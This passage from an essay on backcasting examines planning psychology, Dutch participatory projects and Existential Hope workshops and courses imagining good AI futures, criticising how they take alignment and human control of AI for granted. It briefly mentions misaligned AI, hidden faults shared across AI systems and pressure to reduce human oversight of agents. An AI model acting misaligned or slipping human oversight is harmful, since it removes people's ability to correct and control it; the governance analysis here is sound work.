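- Who paid for the work, and what did they give up to pay for it?
- Who tried to stop the testing, and why did they fail?
- What would have happened in the hospitals if the research had taken five years longer?

If the group can't answer the first question, the facilitator writes "we don't know how anyone could tell" on the tree, which is more useful than writing "alignment solved".

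Some organisers go further and ask people to speak as residents of the future. Timilsina, Kotani and Nakagawa (2020), in *Exploring the possibility of linking and incorporating Future Design in Backcasting*, describe workshops in Japanese towns where participants imagined living 30 years later and discussed public finances or forestry from that point of view. Experimenters have tested the idea with a game in which six groups of three play successive generations. Each group can choose the sustainable option, which leaves things as they are for the next group, or take more money and impose an irreversible cost on later groups. Players who first considered the later groups' point of view chose the sustainable option more often.

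That is evidence that the exercise changes what people want, but not that it makes them better at finding conditions. Still, a participant who has spent an hour imagining herself as a patient in 2040 may be quicker to ask why she should trust the ward's computer.

### Recording disagreement

Readers of the report need to know if the group disagreed about whether a treaty is necessary, even if facilitators prefer the tidiness of consensus. Before discussing a condition, each participant can write down privately whether it is necessary and how likely people are to meet it by the date. The organiser then records the spread of answers, since an average of 0.5 could mean that five people said 0.9 and five said 0.1.

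People can also agree on a condition without agreeing on the reasons for it. A civil-liberties lawyer may want AI inspectors because she distrusts the government, and a general may want them because he distrusts the companies. The organiser should write down both reasons, because the agreement may collapse if the inspectors turn out to report to the general. In Future Design, the Japanese approach, participants similarly leave later generations a written account of the reasons for their decisions.

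### Backcasting as social learning

In *Future subjunctive* (2003), Robinson proposed a "second generation" of backcasting, in which the desired future emerges from the exercise instead of being fixed by analysts at the start. His example was a project in the Georgia Basin, the region around Vancouver. Residents made choices about things such as housing and transport in a computer model, which showed them what their region might look like decades later. They could then go back and choose differently.

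Robinson's case rests on the idea that people don't have settled preferences about distant futures. Someone may want a detached house for every family until she sees how much farmland that would use up. If preferences form as people discover consequences, experts can't collect them with a questionnaire and plan accordingly. The plan then matters less than what participants learn about the consequences of their choices and about one another's values.

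This approach is attractive for AI, where any plan written in 2026 will soon be out of date. An official who has understood why a hospital must be able to switch off its AI can apply the lesson to a system that nobody at the workshop imagined. The approach also treats the group's changes of mind as a result instead of a nuisance.

But an organiser can claim that participants learned a great deal even if the workshop changed nothing. And if the end state may change during the exercise, a group that finds human control difficult can decide that it never wanted much control. Keeping the earlier versions lets outsiders judge whether the group learned something or just dropped a difficult condition. The organiser can also test the learning by asking participants to list the conditions for a good outcome before the workshop, and again three months later without notes. If alignment appears only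 in the earlier lists, the participants learned less than they reported on their feedback forms.

### Experiments on thinking backward

Psychologists have tested several parts of backcasting separately. In *Back to the future: Temporal perspective in the explanation of events*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events described as either certain or merely possible, and separately varied whether the events were in the past or the future. People explained events more fully when they were described as certain, and gave more reasons that were specific actions. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. So asking "By 2040 cancer deaths had halved; how did it happen?" should draw out more than asking "How might cancer deaths halve?"

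The experiments in this research looked at how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not at whether the reasons were correct. Management writers still often cite them as showing that the technique makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. A later experiment by Rollier and Turner also found a difference in quantity rather than quality. People who thought back from a future event produced more planning ideas than people who thought forward, but not better ones, according to *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (Ünlü, 2024).

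The most direct evidence on obstacles comes from four experiments in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned people to plan a task backward from its end, forward from the present, or in no particular order, then asked them to predict how long before the deadline they would finish.

| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No set order | Did backward planners expect more obstacles? |
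|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: get ready for a date | 232 students | 31 minutes early | 43 | 45 | Yes |
| Imagined: write a long essay | 136 students | 2.3 days early | 3.4 | 3.8 | Yes |
| A real project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days early | 3.9 | 4.0 | No |
| A real project of their own | 187 people recruited online | 2.6 days early | 4.1 | 3.3 | No |

Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments, by a modest average of 0.39 standard deviations. The result on obstacles is weaker, because it appeared in the two imagined tasks but not when people planned something they really had to do. Wiese and colleagues report an average effect on obstacles of 0.33 standard deviations, but their table gives almost the same figures for the fourth experiment as for the first. The ratings they report for the fourth experiment imply an effect of about 0.2 instead of 0.43,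 which would lower the average to roughly 0.27.

In the fourth experiment, Wiese and colleagues also checked when people finished. Among the 125 who had completed their projects two weeks later, the forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early but finished 2.0 days early. The backward planners had expected 2.8 days and finished 2.6 days early. People with no set order had predicted 3.0 days, much like the backward planners, but finished only 1.8 days early. The backward planners were more accurate than this last group mainly because they finished sooner, but the differences in finishing time were small enough to be due to chance.

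Backward planners also tended to expect a later start, most clearly in the first and last experiments. Wiese and colleagues suggest that planning backward moves the whole schedule toward the deadline. A group working on AI inspection would benefit from a more realistic finishing date, but starting later would be harmful. The group therefore has good reason to calculate the latest starting dates from lead times instead of trusting people's impressions.

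Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* that backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure, were more confident of reaching their goal, and performed better. In the study described in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference*, students planned their revision for a real final exam in one order or the other, and the backward planners got higher marks. Planning backward helped mainly with complex goals. Ünlü recounts that when students planned for a simpler midterm exam, working backward didn't raise their motivation and made them feel more pressed for time.

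The finding that backward planning made people more confident of success seems at odds with Wiese and colleagues' finding that it made people less optimistic about time. Both may be true, since someone can expect to finish later and still feel surer of finishing. But if a group leaves a workshop feeling confident about 2040, that does not show that its conditions are achievable.

Ünlü tried to reproduce part of this work by asking people to plan an event either one month or six months away. Backward planners were again more confident and felt less time pressure, particularly for the later event. But they didn't find their plans any clearer than forward planners did, and forward planners found the task easier. Six months is also short compared with the horizon of a backcast.

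### Pleasant futures and obstacles

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied what happens when people imagine a good future and stop there. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women on a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about success lost less. Oettingen suggests that pleasant fantasies let people enjoy the result in advance and sap the energy they need to achieve it.

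Her remedy, mental contrasting, is to imagine the wish fulfilled and then the main obstacle in the way. In her experiments, people who did this committed more strongly to goals they thought they could reach and let go of those they thought they couldn't. People who only imagined success distinguished much less between the two. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled studies that combined mental contrasting with "if this happens, I will do that" plans, and found that the combination improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation.

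Oettingen's research is the most relevant of these studies to hopeful scenarios about AI. It suggests that readers may enjoy a vivid picture of 2040 but do nothing about it unless the picture includes the obstacles. It also implies that a good exercise will sometimes persuade people to give up a future they had been planning toward, and organisers should count that as a success.

### How far this is from AI policy

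The tasks in all of these experiments are very different from AI policy. A student revising for an exam controls nearly every step, has passed exams before, and gets a mark within weeks. Halving cancer deaths while keeping AI under control would take fourteen years and the cooperation of companies and states that want different things, and nobody has done it before. Students mostly overlook interruptions and procrastination, whereas the obstacles to an inspection law are people who oppose it. Wiese and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether backward planning helps when people plan in groups, which is how most backcasters work.

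The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that working backward makes a person's plans more realistic, but very little to the idea that it makes a group of officials remember alignment. Researchers could test the second idea directly by giving twenty groups the same end state and having half work backward and half forward. Judges who didn't know which method each group had used could then count the governance conditions in each plan. The researchers could also include human control in the end state for some groups and leave the others to derive it. This would cost less than many of the workshops that organisations already hold.

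### Three Dutch backcasts, years later

The best evidence on what lasts comes from the Netherlands, where the government's Sustainable Technology Development programme introduced participatory backcasting in 1992. The programme looked for technologies that could meet people's future needs with far less harm to the environment. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) compared two of its projects with one from a later international programme, five to ten years after the projects ended. He interviewed about thirty people or pairs of colleagues, and later published the comparison with Thissen and Vergragt as *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011).

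The Novel Protein Foods project ran from 1993 to 1997. Its vision for 2040 was that new protein foods would have replaced 40 per cent of meat. About 30 researchers from nine institutes took part, and the government and companies shared the cost. Years later, Quist found that a good deal of further research had followed and that companies had invested in developing meat substitutes and bringing them to market. The project's manager had gone on to chair the committee of a new research programme on protein foods.

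**Multiple Sustainable Land Use**, from the same programme and years, centred on a vision of farmland that would also serve nature, recreation and water management. It too led to considerable activity, mostly in research but also in government, business and public-interest groups. In both cases Quist saw institutions and rules beginning to change.

Sustainable Household Nutrition ran from 1998 to 2000 and asked how households could eat sustainably. It led to very little in the Netherlands beyond proposals, though Kishita and colleagues say it clearly influenced other researchers.

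Even the two successes were still niches after all that time and had not transformed how the Dutch ate or farmed. Most of their funding came from the government.

Quist attributes the difference partly to how the projects were run. Follow-up was greater where senior people in the participating organisations protected the work, where somebody championed the vision, where participants contributed money or substantial time, and where the organisers focused on what would happen next. Having a single vision also helped. The household project had three visions and a strong academic focus, which Quist lists among the hindrances.

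These explanations are plausible, but three cases are too few to separate them. The household project differed from the others in several of these ways at once. It had also ended only about five years before the interviews, compared with seven or eight for the others. And a food company can sell a meat substitute, whereas no company or ministry is responsible for how households eat. Quist had worked on the protein project and conducted the household one, and one of his thesis supervisors was among his interviewees, so he was not a detached observer. But he reported that his own project had led to very little, so he can hardly have been trying to flatter it.

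The finding about single visions seems to contradict the advice to compare several end states, but the two probably suit different purposes. A government that hasn't decided what it wants should compare several futures, and one that wants companies to invest should eventually choose one.

The Dutch cases also bear on Robinson's argument. Quist looked for "higher-order learning", in which participants change how they see the problem or what they would accept as a solution. He found it in all three projects, including the one that led to almost nothing. Individuals learned fairly easily, but groups found it much harder to reach a shared view. So learning may be worthwhile in itself, but it wasn't enough to make people act.

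### The vision or the conditions

In the two successful cases, people still used the visions years later to decide which direction to take and what to do, and they altered them as new participants joined. Different clusters of projects formed around different versions.

Quist's study can't show whether the original conditions survived, because he tracked visions, networks of people and money, and changes in institutions, and did not check the conditions one by one. Activity can grow even when a condition is no longer met. For example, the protein vision required new foods to replace meat, but a company can sell a successful vegetable burger to people who go on eating as much meat as before. An evaluator who counted products and research grants would still record this as follow-up.

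The same could easily happen with AI. Ten years after the cancer workshop, a drug company might have a thriving discovery programme and a ministry might have AI in forty hospitals. Both might quote the vision in their annual reports. A count of projects inspired by the workshop would look excellent even if nobody had taken up independent inspection.

### Who owns each step

A group can guard against this by giving each condition an owner before the session ends. The owner should have the authority to act, which the region of Zealand lacked over its own energy plan. They should also leave with a first task, a deadline and some money. "The health ministry will draft inspection powers by June, and has two lawyers for it" is a step with an owner, unlike "Stakeholders should explore oversight."

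Some conditions will have no willing owner. At a workshop on AI, these will often be the ones that restrain the people present, such as rules that let an outsider halt a developer's work. The organiser should list them at the top of the published result, marked "no owner", so that readers don't assume somebody is working on them.

Quist advises governments to keep supporting the follow-up for more than ten years. An AI backcast with an end state in 2040 needs a progress check sooner than that. After a year, someone who did not run the workshop should check whether each condition on the list has been met, whether anyone is still working on it, and, if its wording has changed, who changed it and why.

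## How existential-hope projects have used backcasting on AI

According to the notes for Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, the Existential Hope program collects positive and possible scenarios so that more people will commit to a better future. It also wants to begin mapping the developments and challenges on the way there. Backcasting is one way to do this mapping.

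Between 2023 and 2025 the program ran a day of scenario writing, a hackathon and an online course, and produced two long scenarios. These projects used backward planning to differing degrees. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier created Earth 2045, helped organise the hackathon and the course.

### Six futures from one day in 2023

On 27 February 2023, Foresight brought people from various fields to San Francisco for talks and a workshop. Duettmann and Erkers (2023) explain in *Existential Hope Day 2023* that the main purpose was to get a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like, including the "what, how, and why". The workshop produced six scenarios of a few paragraphs each.

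| Scenario | The future | Alignment | Governance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Revolution | AI helps people learn much faster and resolve conflicts | Absent | Stipulated, with concentrated power named as a challenge |
| Multigenerational Habitat in Space | People live on Earth and in spaceships with fish ponds and cheap energy | Absent, as is AI itself | Absent |
| AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing | AI coaches help people act on their deeper values | Stipulated, and named as something society must ensure | Absent |
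| Good Singularity | Technology advances at the best possible rate and everyone has a basic income | Stipulated | A "true truth system" keeps institutions accountable |
| Flying Cows | Clean energy powers flying bicycles, and networks have no central owner | Absent | Corporate control of AI named as a challenge |
| Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia | AGI and clean energy bring abundance, and AI mediates for communities | Absent | Absent |

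None of the six explains how anyone achieved alignment. AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing comes closest, because it says society has to make sure AI aligns with people's values, but it doesn't say who in society would do this or how they would test it. The Paretotopia scenario also uses the word "align", but it means people aligning with whatever gives their own lives meaning. It doesn't discuss whether the AGI that assists them does what they intend.

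The projects handle governance slightly better. Two groups saw that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI, but neither described how to prevent it. Flying Cows puts its energy system on a decentralised platform that runs on peer-to-peer networks. It describes a world without the problem, but not how people took AI back from the companies that controlled it.

Good Singularity looks the most like a backcast because it has dates. After ten years there are fewer wars, a thriving economy, activist groups that start up faster, higher approval ratings for Congress, and windfall trusts like the one in Earth 2045. After fifty years the good future has fully arrived. But the ten-year changes are signs of progress, and most of them would fail the deletion test for conditions. For example, the good future could arrive while Congress remained unpopular. All the signs could also appear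 in a world where nobody can control AI. A booming economy with windfall profits is roughly what one would expect if companies released powerful systems without waiting for tests.

The participants almost certainly knew about alignment, since one of that day's recorded conversations, between Gaia Dempsey of the forecasting platform Metaculus and Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute, was about forecasting in AI alignment. The scenarios are not backcasts, and Duettmann and Erkers don't present them as such. They offer a rough baseline for what well-informed people write about a hopeful future when nobody makes them work backward from it. Six short texts are weak evidence, but they suggest that knowing about a condition isn't enough to make people include it.

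### Nine institutions in two days

On 5 and 6 February 2024, Foresight and FLI brought 61 participants, mentors and judges together in San Francisco to design institutions for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. Erkers (2024) describes the method in *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*. Participants first listed what they wanted from transformative AI and picked out 36 goals. They then looked at which existing institutions served those goals and where those institutions fell short, and designed new ones to fill the gaps.

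This begins as a backcast does, but the goals had no common date, and many were already conditions for a good future. One, for example, was "Establish a Global AI Treaty with an enforcement mechanism." A good future might need such a treaty, but few people would want it for its own sake. In effect, the participants started halfway down a condition tree. This made governance hard to overlook, but it also meant that nobody had to show which good future would fail without the treaty.

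Each participant had three votes to divide among six categories of goals. Global governance and cooperation received 40 votes, ethical and safe development 31, human potential and agency 26, and sustainable development and equality 17. The other two categories, on shared knowledge and scenario planning, received 14 each. Governance and safety together received half of the 142 votes, but governance had been marginal in the 2023 scenarios.

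The groups also explained why present institutions would not be enough, which is a good way to identify what the desired future requires. On testing AI systems, they noted that the American standards agency lacked money and expertise, that the EU's AI Office had trouble hiring, and that the American aviation regulator didn't understand advanced models well. On military AI, they thought that diplomats lacked the technical knowledge for useful talks between the United States and China, and that domestic politics drew attention away from cooperation. On regulation, they described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting alone even though all would gain from acting together.

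Nine teams then drafted an institution each.

| Institution | What it was meant to secure | An early step or measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Foundation | Consumer AI products that improve people's lives | A well-being index and a public certificate for products |
| Global Deliberation Coordinator | Fair and rapid global decisions by representative assemblies | Organisations promise in advance to use the service |
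| Scenario Planning Institution | Public awareness of AI futures that governments, companies and armies miss | Models of overlooked scenarios reach the public |
| Evals for Evals Institute | Trustworthy tests of AI systems before release | A protocol for certifying the testers, for use by the EU's AI Office |
| World Convention on Transformative AI | A global conference on governing AI | Governments commit to take part once AI reaches agreed milestones |
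| Common Knowledge Generator | A shared, verified source of information on complex issues | More people can use sources in many languages |
| Delphi Collaboration Protocol | Up-to-date models of the world for decision-makers | A pilot on problems whose answers are already known |
| Open Source BCI Project | Brain-computer interfaces that protect privacy and human agency | Scientists and technology companies adopt the software |
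| SECHI Institute | Software that simulates the Earth and helps people manage it | A working demonstration based on real data |

The teams' ambitions differed widely. One goal of the brain-computer project was to raise everyone's baseline happiness a thousandfold, which nobody could check. A protocol for certifying AI testers is much easier to judge, because people can see whether a regulator has adopted it.

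The World Convention has the most interesting design for a backcaster because it partly solves the problem of planning for a capability without a known date. Its team wanted states and others to commit in advance to take part once certain technological milestones showed that transformative AI was on the way. Governments that disagree about when it will arrive can still sign, since the commitment takes effect only if the milestones occur. But the milestones must come early enough to leave time for negotiation. If a treaty takes eight years, as the cancer group assumed, a conference that opens when transformative AI arrives will produce one eight years too late. The team listed research to define the milestones among its next steps.

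No team set out to organise alignment research itself, though the brain-computer team hoped its devices would help with alignment. The group that discussed human augmentation wanted to find out whether alignment might require it, and a backcast should answer such questions about what is necessary. The Evals for Evals Institute would make sure that competent people tested AI systems, but this helps only if tests exist that can expose a misaligned system. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic suggest that competent outsiders may still be unable to rule out misalignment.

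The judges scored each proposal on its likely impact, its feasibility and the quality of its prototype. They gave $10,000 to the Flourishing Foundation and $5,000 each to the Global Deliberation Coordinator and the Scenario Planning Institution. The Evals for Evals Institute and the World Convention, the proposals most directly concerned with checking AI systems and agreeing on rules for them, won nothing. The judges may well have been right about the merits, but this kind of contest probably favours institutions that need few people's permission. A team can mock up a well-being survey in two days, but it can't show in that time that the Chinese government would consent to a proposal.

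In May 2024, *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) reported that the three winners were being turned into real institutions. Two of the plans already looked different. The Scenario Planning Institution had become the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which would run war games and role-plays to prepare policymakers and technologists. It had also moved closer to alignment, counting misaligned AI among the dangers. The Flourishing Foundation would now turn research into measures of well-being, support new products and build a movement. The description no longer mentioned the public certificate, though a short summary may have left it out. If the foundation did drop it, it lost the part of its plan that could have embarrassed a company.

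### A 2035 in which AI is still a tool

The online course has the clearest claim to be backcasting. According to *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the Future of Life Institute's list of its projects, the course dates from February 2025 and teaches backcasting and worldbuilding, which means describing an imagined society in consistent detail. Learners watch about an hour and a half of video while filling in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*, and can then submit their world to a public gallery.

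All the learners start from the same description of 2035, in which "AI is still a tool—powerful, but under human direction." It speeds up discoveries in healthcare, energy, materials and space. But automation has disrupted office and professional work, rules on matters such as basic income haven't kept up, and many people are missing out on AI's benefits. Existential Hope tells learners to build within these constraints.

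This end state is better than most hopeful ones because it includes failures, so a learner has to think about the people who lost out. But the failures also make the first sentence puzzling. Governments were too slow to support people who lost their jobs, yet somebody acted quickly enough to keep very powerful AI under human direction. Perhaps companies did it voluntarily, or perhaps control turned out to be easy. Asking how this happened would start a useful backcast, but the worksheet treats control as a premise. The word "still" makes the missing explanation easier to overlook, because it suggests that things have stayed as they were.

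The fourth of the course's five modules is the backcast, with eight questions. A learner interested in energy might answer them like this:

| Question, in short | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is your 2035 vision? | Cheap batteries designed with AI keep the lights on in every village in the country |
| 2. What happened in 2030? | A public laboratory used AI to find a battery material that needs no lithium |
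| 3. What happened in 2033? | The first factory opened, and a state bank lent villages the money to buy batteries |
| 4. What marked success in 2035? | The last village without reliable power received its batteries |
| 5. What is one obstacle or ethical tension? | People who sold diesel for generators lost their income |
| 6. What other paths were possible? | The government could have extended the national grid |
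| 7. What could someone do today? | Pay for the laboratory |
| 8. What is too idealistic, and how could you fix it? | Factories open late, so building should start a year earlier |

A teacher would have little reason to complain about these thoughtful answers. None of them addresses how AI stayed under human direction, because none of the questions requires it. A learner could name this as an obstacle under question 5, but diesel sellers are an equally good answer.

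The questions are also in an odd order for a backcast. After describing 2035, the learner goes back to 2030 and then moves forward to 2033 and 2035. Wilson and colleagues noticed the same habit in some planning groups. This order encourages learners to tell a story in which each success is followed by a bigger one. If they worked backward from the batteries, they would have to ask what the factory needed before it could open, and might discover a shortage of engineers or a patent dispute.

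Question 7 is about today and question 2 is about 2030, so the learner also never has to account for the years between. Several of the forecasters whose dates the cancer group used expect AI to match human experts by about 2030. If they are right, people will have to secure control during those years.

Existential Hope could fix most of this by reversing the dates and asking about the premise:

- In 2035 AI is under human direction. Who could have ended that, and what stopped them?
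- What did those people need to have in place by 2033?
- What had to happen before 2030 to make that possible?
- Is anyone working on it now?

Questions 5, 6 and 8 deserve credit because many professional backcasts have nothing like them. Oettingen's experiments suggest that people choose their goals more sensibly when they imagine an obstacle as well as a success. Asking for other paths makes the learner look for alternatives, as a group does when it draws an "any of these" fork on a condition tree. Question 8 asks for an improvement as well as a criticism. The weakness is that learners criticise their own plans, but human direction of AI came from Existential Hope, so learners are unlikely to see it as theirs to question.

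Other parts of the worksheet come closer to the subject. In the second module, learners say whether their world uses "Tool AI or Replacement AI", and in the third they describe a governance mechanism that upholds at least two of their values. A good teacher could use either exercise to ask why companies that would profit from replacing people had settled for tools. Without that prompting, a learner can answer "Tool AI" and not explain how it came about.

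### What a beginners' exercise may assume

The organisers reasonably defend the course as an introduction for newcomers. Erkers, in *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, explains that it requires no technical background. One of the organisers, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elte, wrote in *elteerkers's quick takes* that the course was meant to be accessible and probably had no new ideas for people who already worried about AI risk. elte also invited criticism for the next version. Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI* describes the goal as getting more people, not only technologists and policymakers, to think about and shape how AI develops.

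Beginners can't derive everything in ninety minutes. If the course had opened with how to verify that an AI system is aligned, many of them would have left before imagining anything. The worksheet also states its assumptions, unlike many professional scenarios. The lectures cover some of what the worksheet omits. Anthony Aguirre of FLI speaks about existential risk, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, speaks about the companies that build the most advanced AI.

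This defence works well for a first lesson but less well for alignment, because elte listed alignment among the subjects the course was meant to bring to more people. Someone who finishes the worksheet has practised thinking about energy, jobs and institutions, but may come away believing that control of AI can be taken for granted. One added question would take a beginner about five minutes.

The defence is weaker still when the worlds are entered in a competition. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* site announced a $10,000 challenge for 2026, which required entrants to take the course. Entries had to describe futures in which "AI has gone right". Judges would look for imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition close enough to today's world that "you could trace a path there". That last criterion is a good one, and human control is the part of the path that most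 needs tracing. But the six prizes were for the best overall world, visuals, technology, vision, transformed sector and institution, and none was for the path. An entrant who had worked out how people kept AI under control could hope to win only for the institution that did it ($1,000) or for the whole world ($5,000).

In Promptopia 2035, one of the worlds in the gallery, AI "exists mainly as Tool AI". The entry follows the worksheet, which did not require an explanation of why AI stayed that way.

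### AI Pathways

In August 2025 the program published Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, a more ambitious project for experienced readers. It consists of two scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In one, people use tool AI, often in narrow fields, to get much of what they hope for from AGI. The other is about d/acc, an approach to technology that favours decentralised, democratic and defensive progress.

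Foresight Institute began its announcement by asking what futures are possible if people steer AI in different directions, "and what would it actually take to get there?" Petrini and Erkers gave each scenario a timeline, enabling conditions, tensions and trade-offs. They designed each to be "plausible given specific conditions", so their optimism is conditional. In a separate notice on the forum LessWrong, Foresight Institute called the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

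The project has two end states with different goals, so readers can compare what each requires. Petrini and Erkers interviewed or took comments from two separate groups of 13 people, one for each scenario. The tool AI group included the economist Anton Korinek and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped coin the term "existential hope". The published account of the process describes interviews and rounds of feedback, but no step in which anyone worked backward from 2035. The scenarios may still contain conditions derived from their end states, since an expert who objects that a company would never agree to something has identified such a condition.

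The central condition of the tool AI scenario, however, is that people control AI, which the scenario meets by defining tool AI as controllable. The home page sums up the scenario with the question "What happens if we choose to scale tools, not agents?" An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The question assumes this choice has been made, although making it is the hardest part of the path, and doesn't specify who makes it. "We" could mean five companies, two governments or everyone who buys software.

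Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a more precise definition, which makes the missing conditions easier to find. It separates autonomy, generality and high capability. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and not autonomous. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, was extremely capable at one thing. Aguirre counts all of these as tools. He thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management, and he wants to keep the "Gate" closed to systems that combine all three. Tools can still be dangerous, and Aguirre gives a chainsaw as an example, but a chainsaw, unlike a pet tiger, has no aims of its own.

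Working backward from a closed gate in 2035 gives at least four conditions. Inspectors must be able to measure how autonomous, general and capable a system is. Some authority must forbid systems that combine all three. That authority must be able to enforce the rule against companies and states that would gain from breaking it. And tools must be good enough that most people don't feel they are giving up a lot.

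The scenario was written chiefly to explore the last of these, which matters for the others too because what tools can do affects how hard they will be to govern. If tools can deliver nine-tenths of the medical progress that AGI would, a government has little reason to cheat on a treaty. If they can deliver only a third, the rule will need far stronger enforcement, because every patient with an incurable disease will have a reason to want it repealed.

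In a recorded interview, Foresight asked Aguirre to test the scenario, including its trade-offs, incentives, legal liability and plausibility. These were the right subjects, but Aguirre had contributed to the scenario and is one of the best-known advocates of tool AI, so someone who builds agents for a living would have tested it harder.

### The defensive path

The second end state comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says he is enthusiastic about technology in general but worried that superintelligent AI could bring disaster or permanently disempower people if developers build it in the wrong way. He proposes speeding up technology selectively, favouring what helps people defend themselves over what helps them do harm. Examples would be faster vaccine development and software that is hard to hack.

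According to Foresight, writers had often left d/acc abstract, partly because its supporters deliberately allow many versions of it. The scenario was an attempt to make it concrete, with bottom-up coordination, infrastructure that protects privacy, and systems that can withstand attack.

Working backward from this future gives a different list of conditions. Defence has to stay ahead of attack in every field where a small group could do enormous damage, but no one has to keep every developer within set limits. Biology is probably the hardest case, because an engineered virus could kill millions of people while the defenders were still building factories. Someone also has to pay for defences that protect everybody, including people who contribute nothing. Alignment is still a condition, because the AI systems that run the defences must do what their owners intend. Spreading AI among many owners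 helps prevent any one of them from becoming a tyrant, but it doesn't protect against a hidden fault that all their systems share.

The two paths are also in tension. An authority strong enough to restrict AI developers to building tools is the kind of central power that d/acc's supporters distrust. But if anyone can run a powerful model privately, inspectors will struggle to find out whether it is only a tool. Erkers discussed the trade-offs of decentralisation, and how the two paths might be combined, in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). A combination might keep strict rules for the few developers who can build the most capable systems and leave weaker systems open to everyone else. Planners would then need to set the capability threshold and revise it as computers become cheaper.

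A few conditions appear on both lists, such as strong computer security and reliable ways to test what an AI system can do.

### Milestones that outsiders can check

Foresight also turned key milestones from each scenario into forecasting questions on Metaculus, where anyone can estimate the chance of an event. It offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The prize closed in November 2025, but the questions remain open until 2030.

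Forecasting questions are a useful addition to a backcast. Each one must be worded precisely enough for someone to settle it later, so it is hard to write one about something as vague as AI development going well. The questions also stay public. If Petrini and Erkers revised a scenario in 2027 and left out a milestone that was going badly, readers could still find the original question on Metaculus and see how likely people thought the milestone was.

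The protection covers only the milestones that were turned into forecasting questions. The questions that are easiest to settle, such as whether a law has passed, may not be the most important. Forecasts that stop in 2030 also don't cover the second half of the path to 2035.

### Tool AI after the spread of agents

The tool AI scenario is set in 2035, but its premise has already been tested. As of late 2026, companies widely use leading AI models as agents, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

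*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high capability doesn't strictly require agency. A system that researchers call an oracle could answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals. Another proposal, "Scientist AI", would explain observations and model the world while taking few or no actions. But the paper also identifies economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy. For example, an insurer saves much less money if its staff must approve every step of every claim than if an agent settles the claims overnight.

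Limiting developers to building tools rather than agents is also harder than it sounds, because an agent can be mostly a tool with a short program around it. The program prompts a model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. A rule that applied only to AI developers would therefore not cover customers who build their own agents, and anyone who has downloaded a capable model can build one in private.

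This doesn't make the end state impossible, but it changes the path to it. When the course began, a learner could imagine that companies would hold back from building general-purpose agents. A path that starts now must include withdrawing or restricting agents that many businesses already depend on. Someone must decide which agents can stay, perhaps those that do one narrow job, and win over, pay off or outvote the businesses that lose the rest. Someone must also persuade rival countries to adopt the same limits. These conditions belong near the top of the tree, and there are nine years to meet them.

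Defining "tool" more loosely would preserve the end state, but almost every agent in use today would then count as a tool, and the course's 2035 scenario would already have arrived. The worksheet's definition, AI "under human direction", is loose enough to allow this. A manager who tells an agent on Friday to rewrite the company's accounting software and looks at the result on Monday could claim to have directed it. Foresight's announcement of AI Pathways is stricter, referring to systems with "limited agency", and Aguirre's gate would exclude an agent that was also general and highly capable. Anyone who uses these scenarios should write down their definition before they start and keep to it even when it excludes a popular product.

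## Workshops that took AI backcasting to policymakers and outside experts

On 12 June 2024, RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy, and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington. The twelve participants imagined that AI had made 2045 a good time to be alive and explained how that had happened. They included two former members of Congress, one from each party, along with business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts and staff from the executive branch. The Long Run Institute supplied historians' material. The participants worked in two groups, one of which planned backward from an imagined future that had won a prize from the Existential Hope program.

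In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) describe the workshop as a pilot for combining backcasting with history. They worried that AI might change society so much that people couldn't picture the result. Comparing guesses with past events could make the discussion more realistic, and recalling how different the past was from the present could make it bolder.

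### Authors of a 2045 bestseller

Before the workshop, participants received two pages on each future and about thirty pages of history. At the workshop, the organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller, published in 2045, about how AI had surprised everyone by enabling human flourishing. After an hour the groups reported back, and a journalist who covers AI interviewed their spokespeople as if they were the authors. Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases. The groups then had another hour to revise their paths, and everyone finished by discussing near-term policy.

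The bestseller is a good device because it treats the outcome as certain. In experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave fuller explanations when an outcome was treated that way. The journalist was also a good idea, because a reporter can press for a name or a date when a polite facilitator would let the matter drop.

But the groups spent only two of the seven hours on their paths, and the questions went forward in time, like those in Existential Hope's worksheet. The groups had to describe the key actions from 2025 to 2030, then how later events played out and what surprises had helped or hindered.

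### Rising Choir and The Singularis

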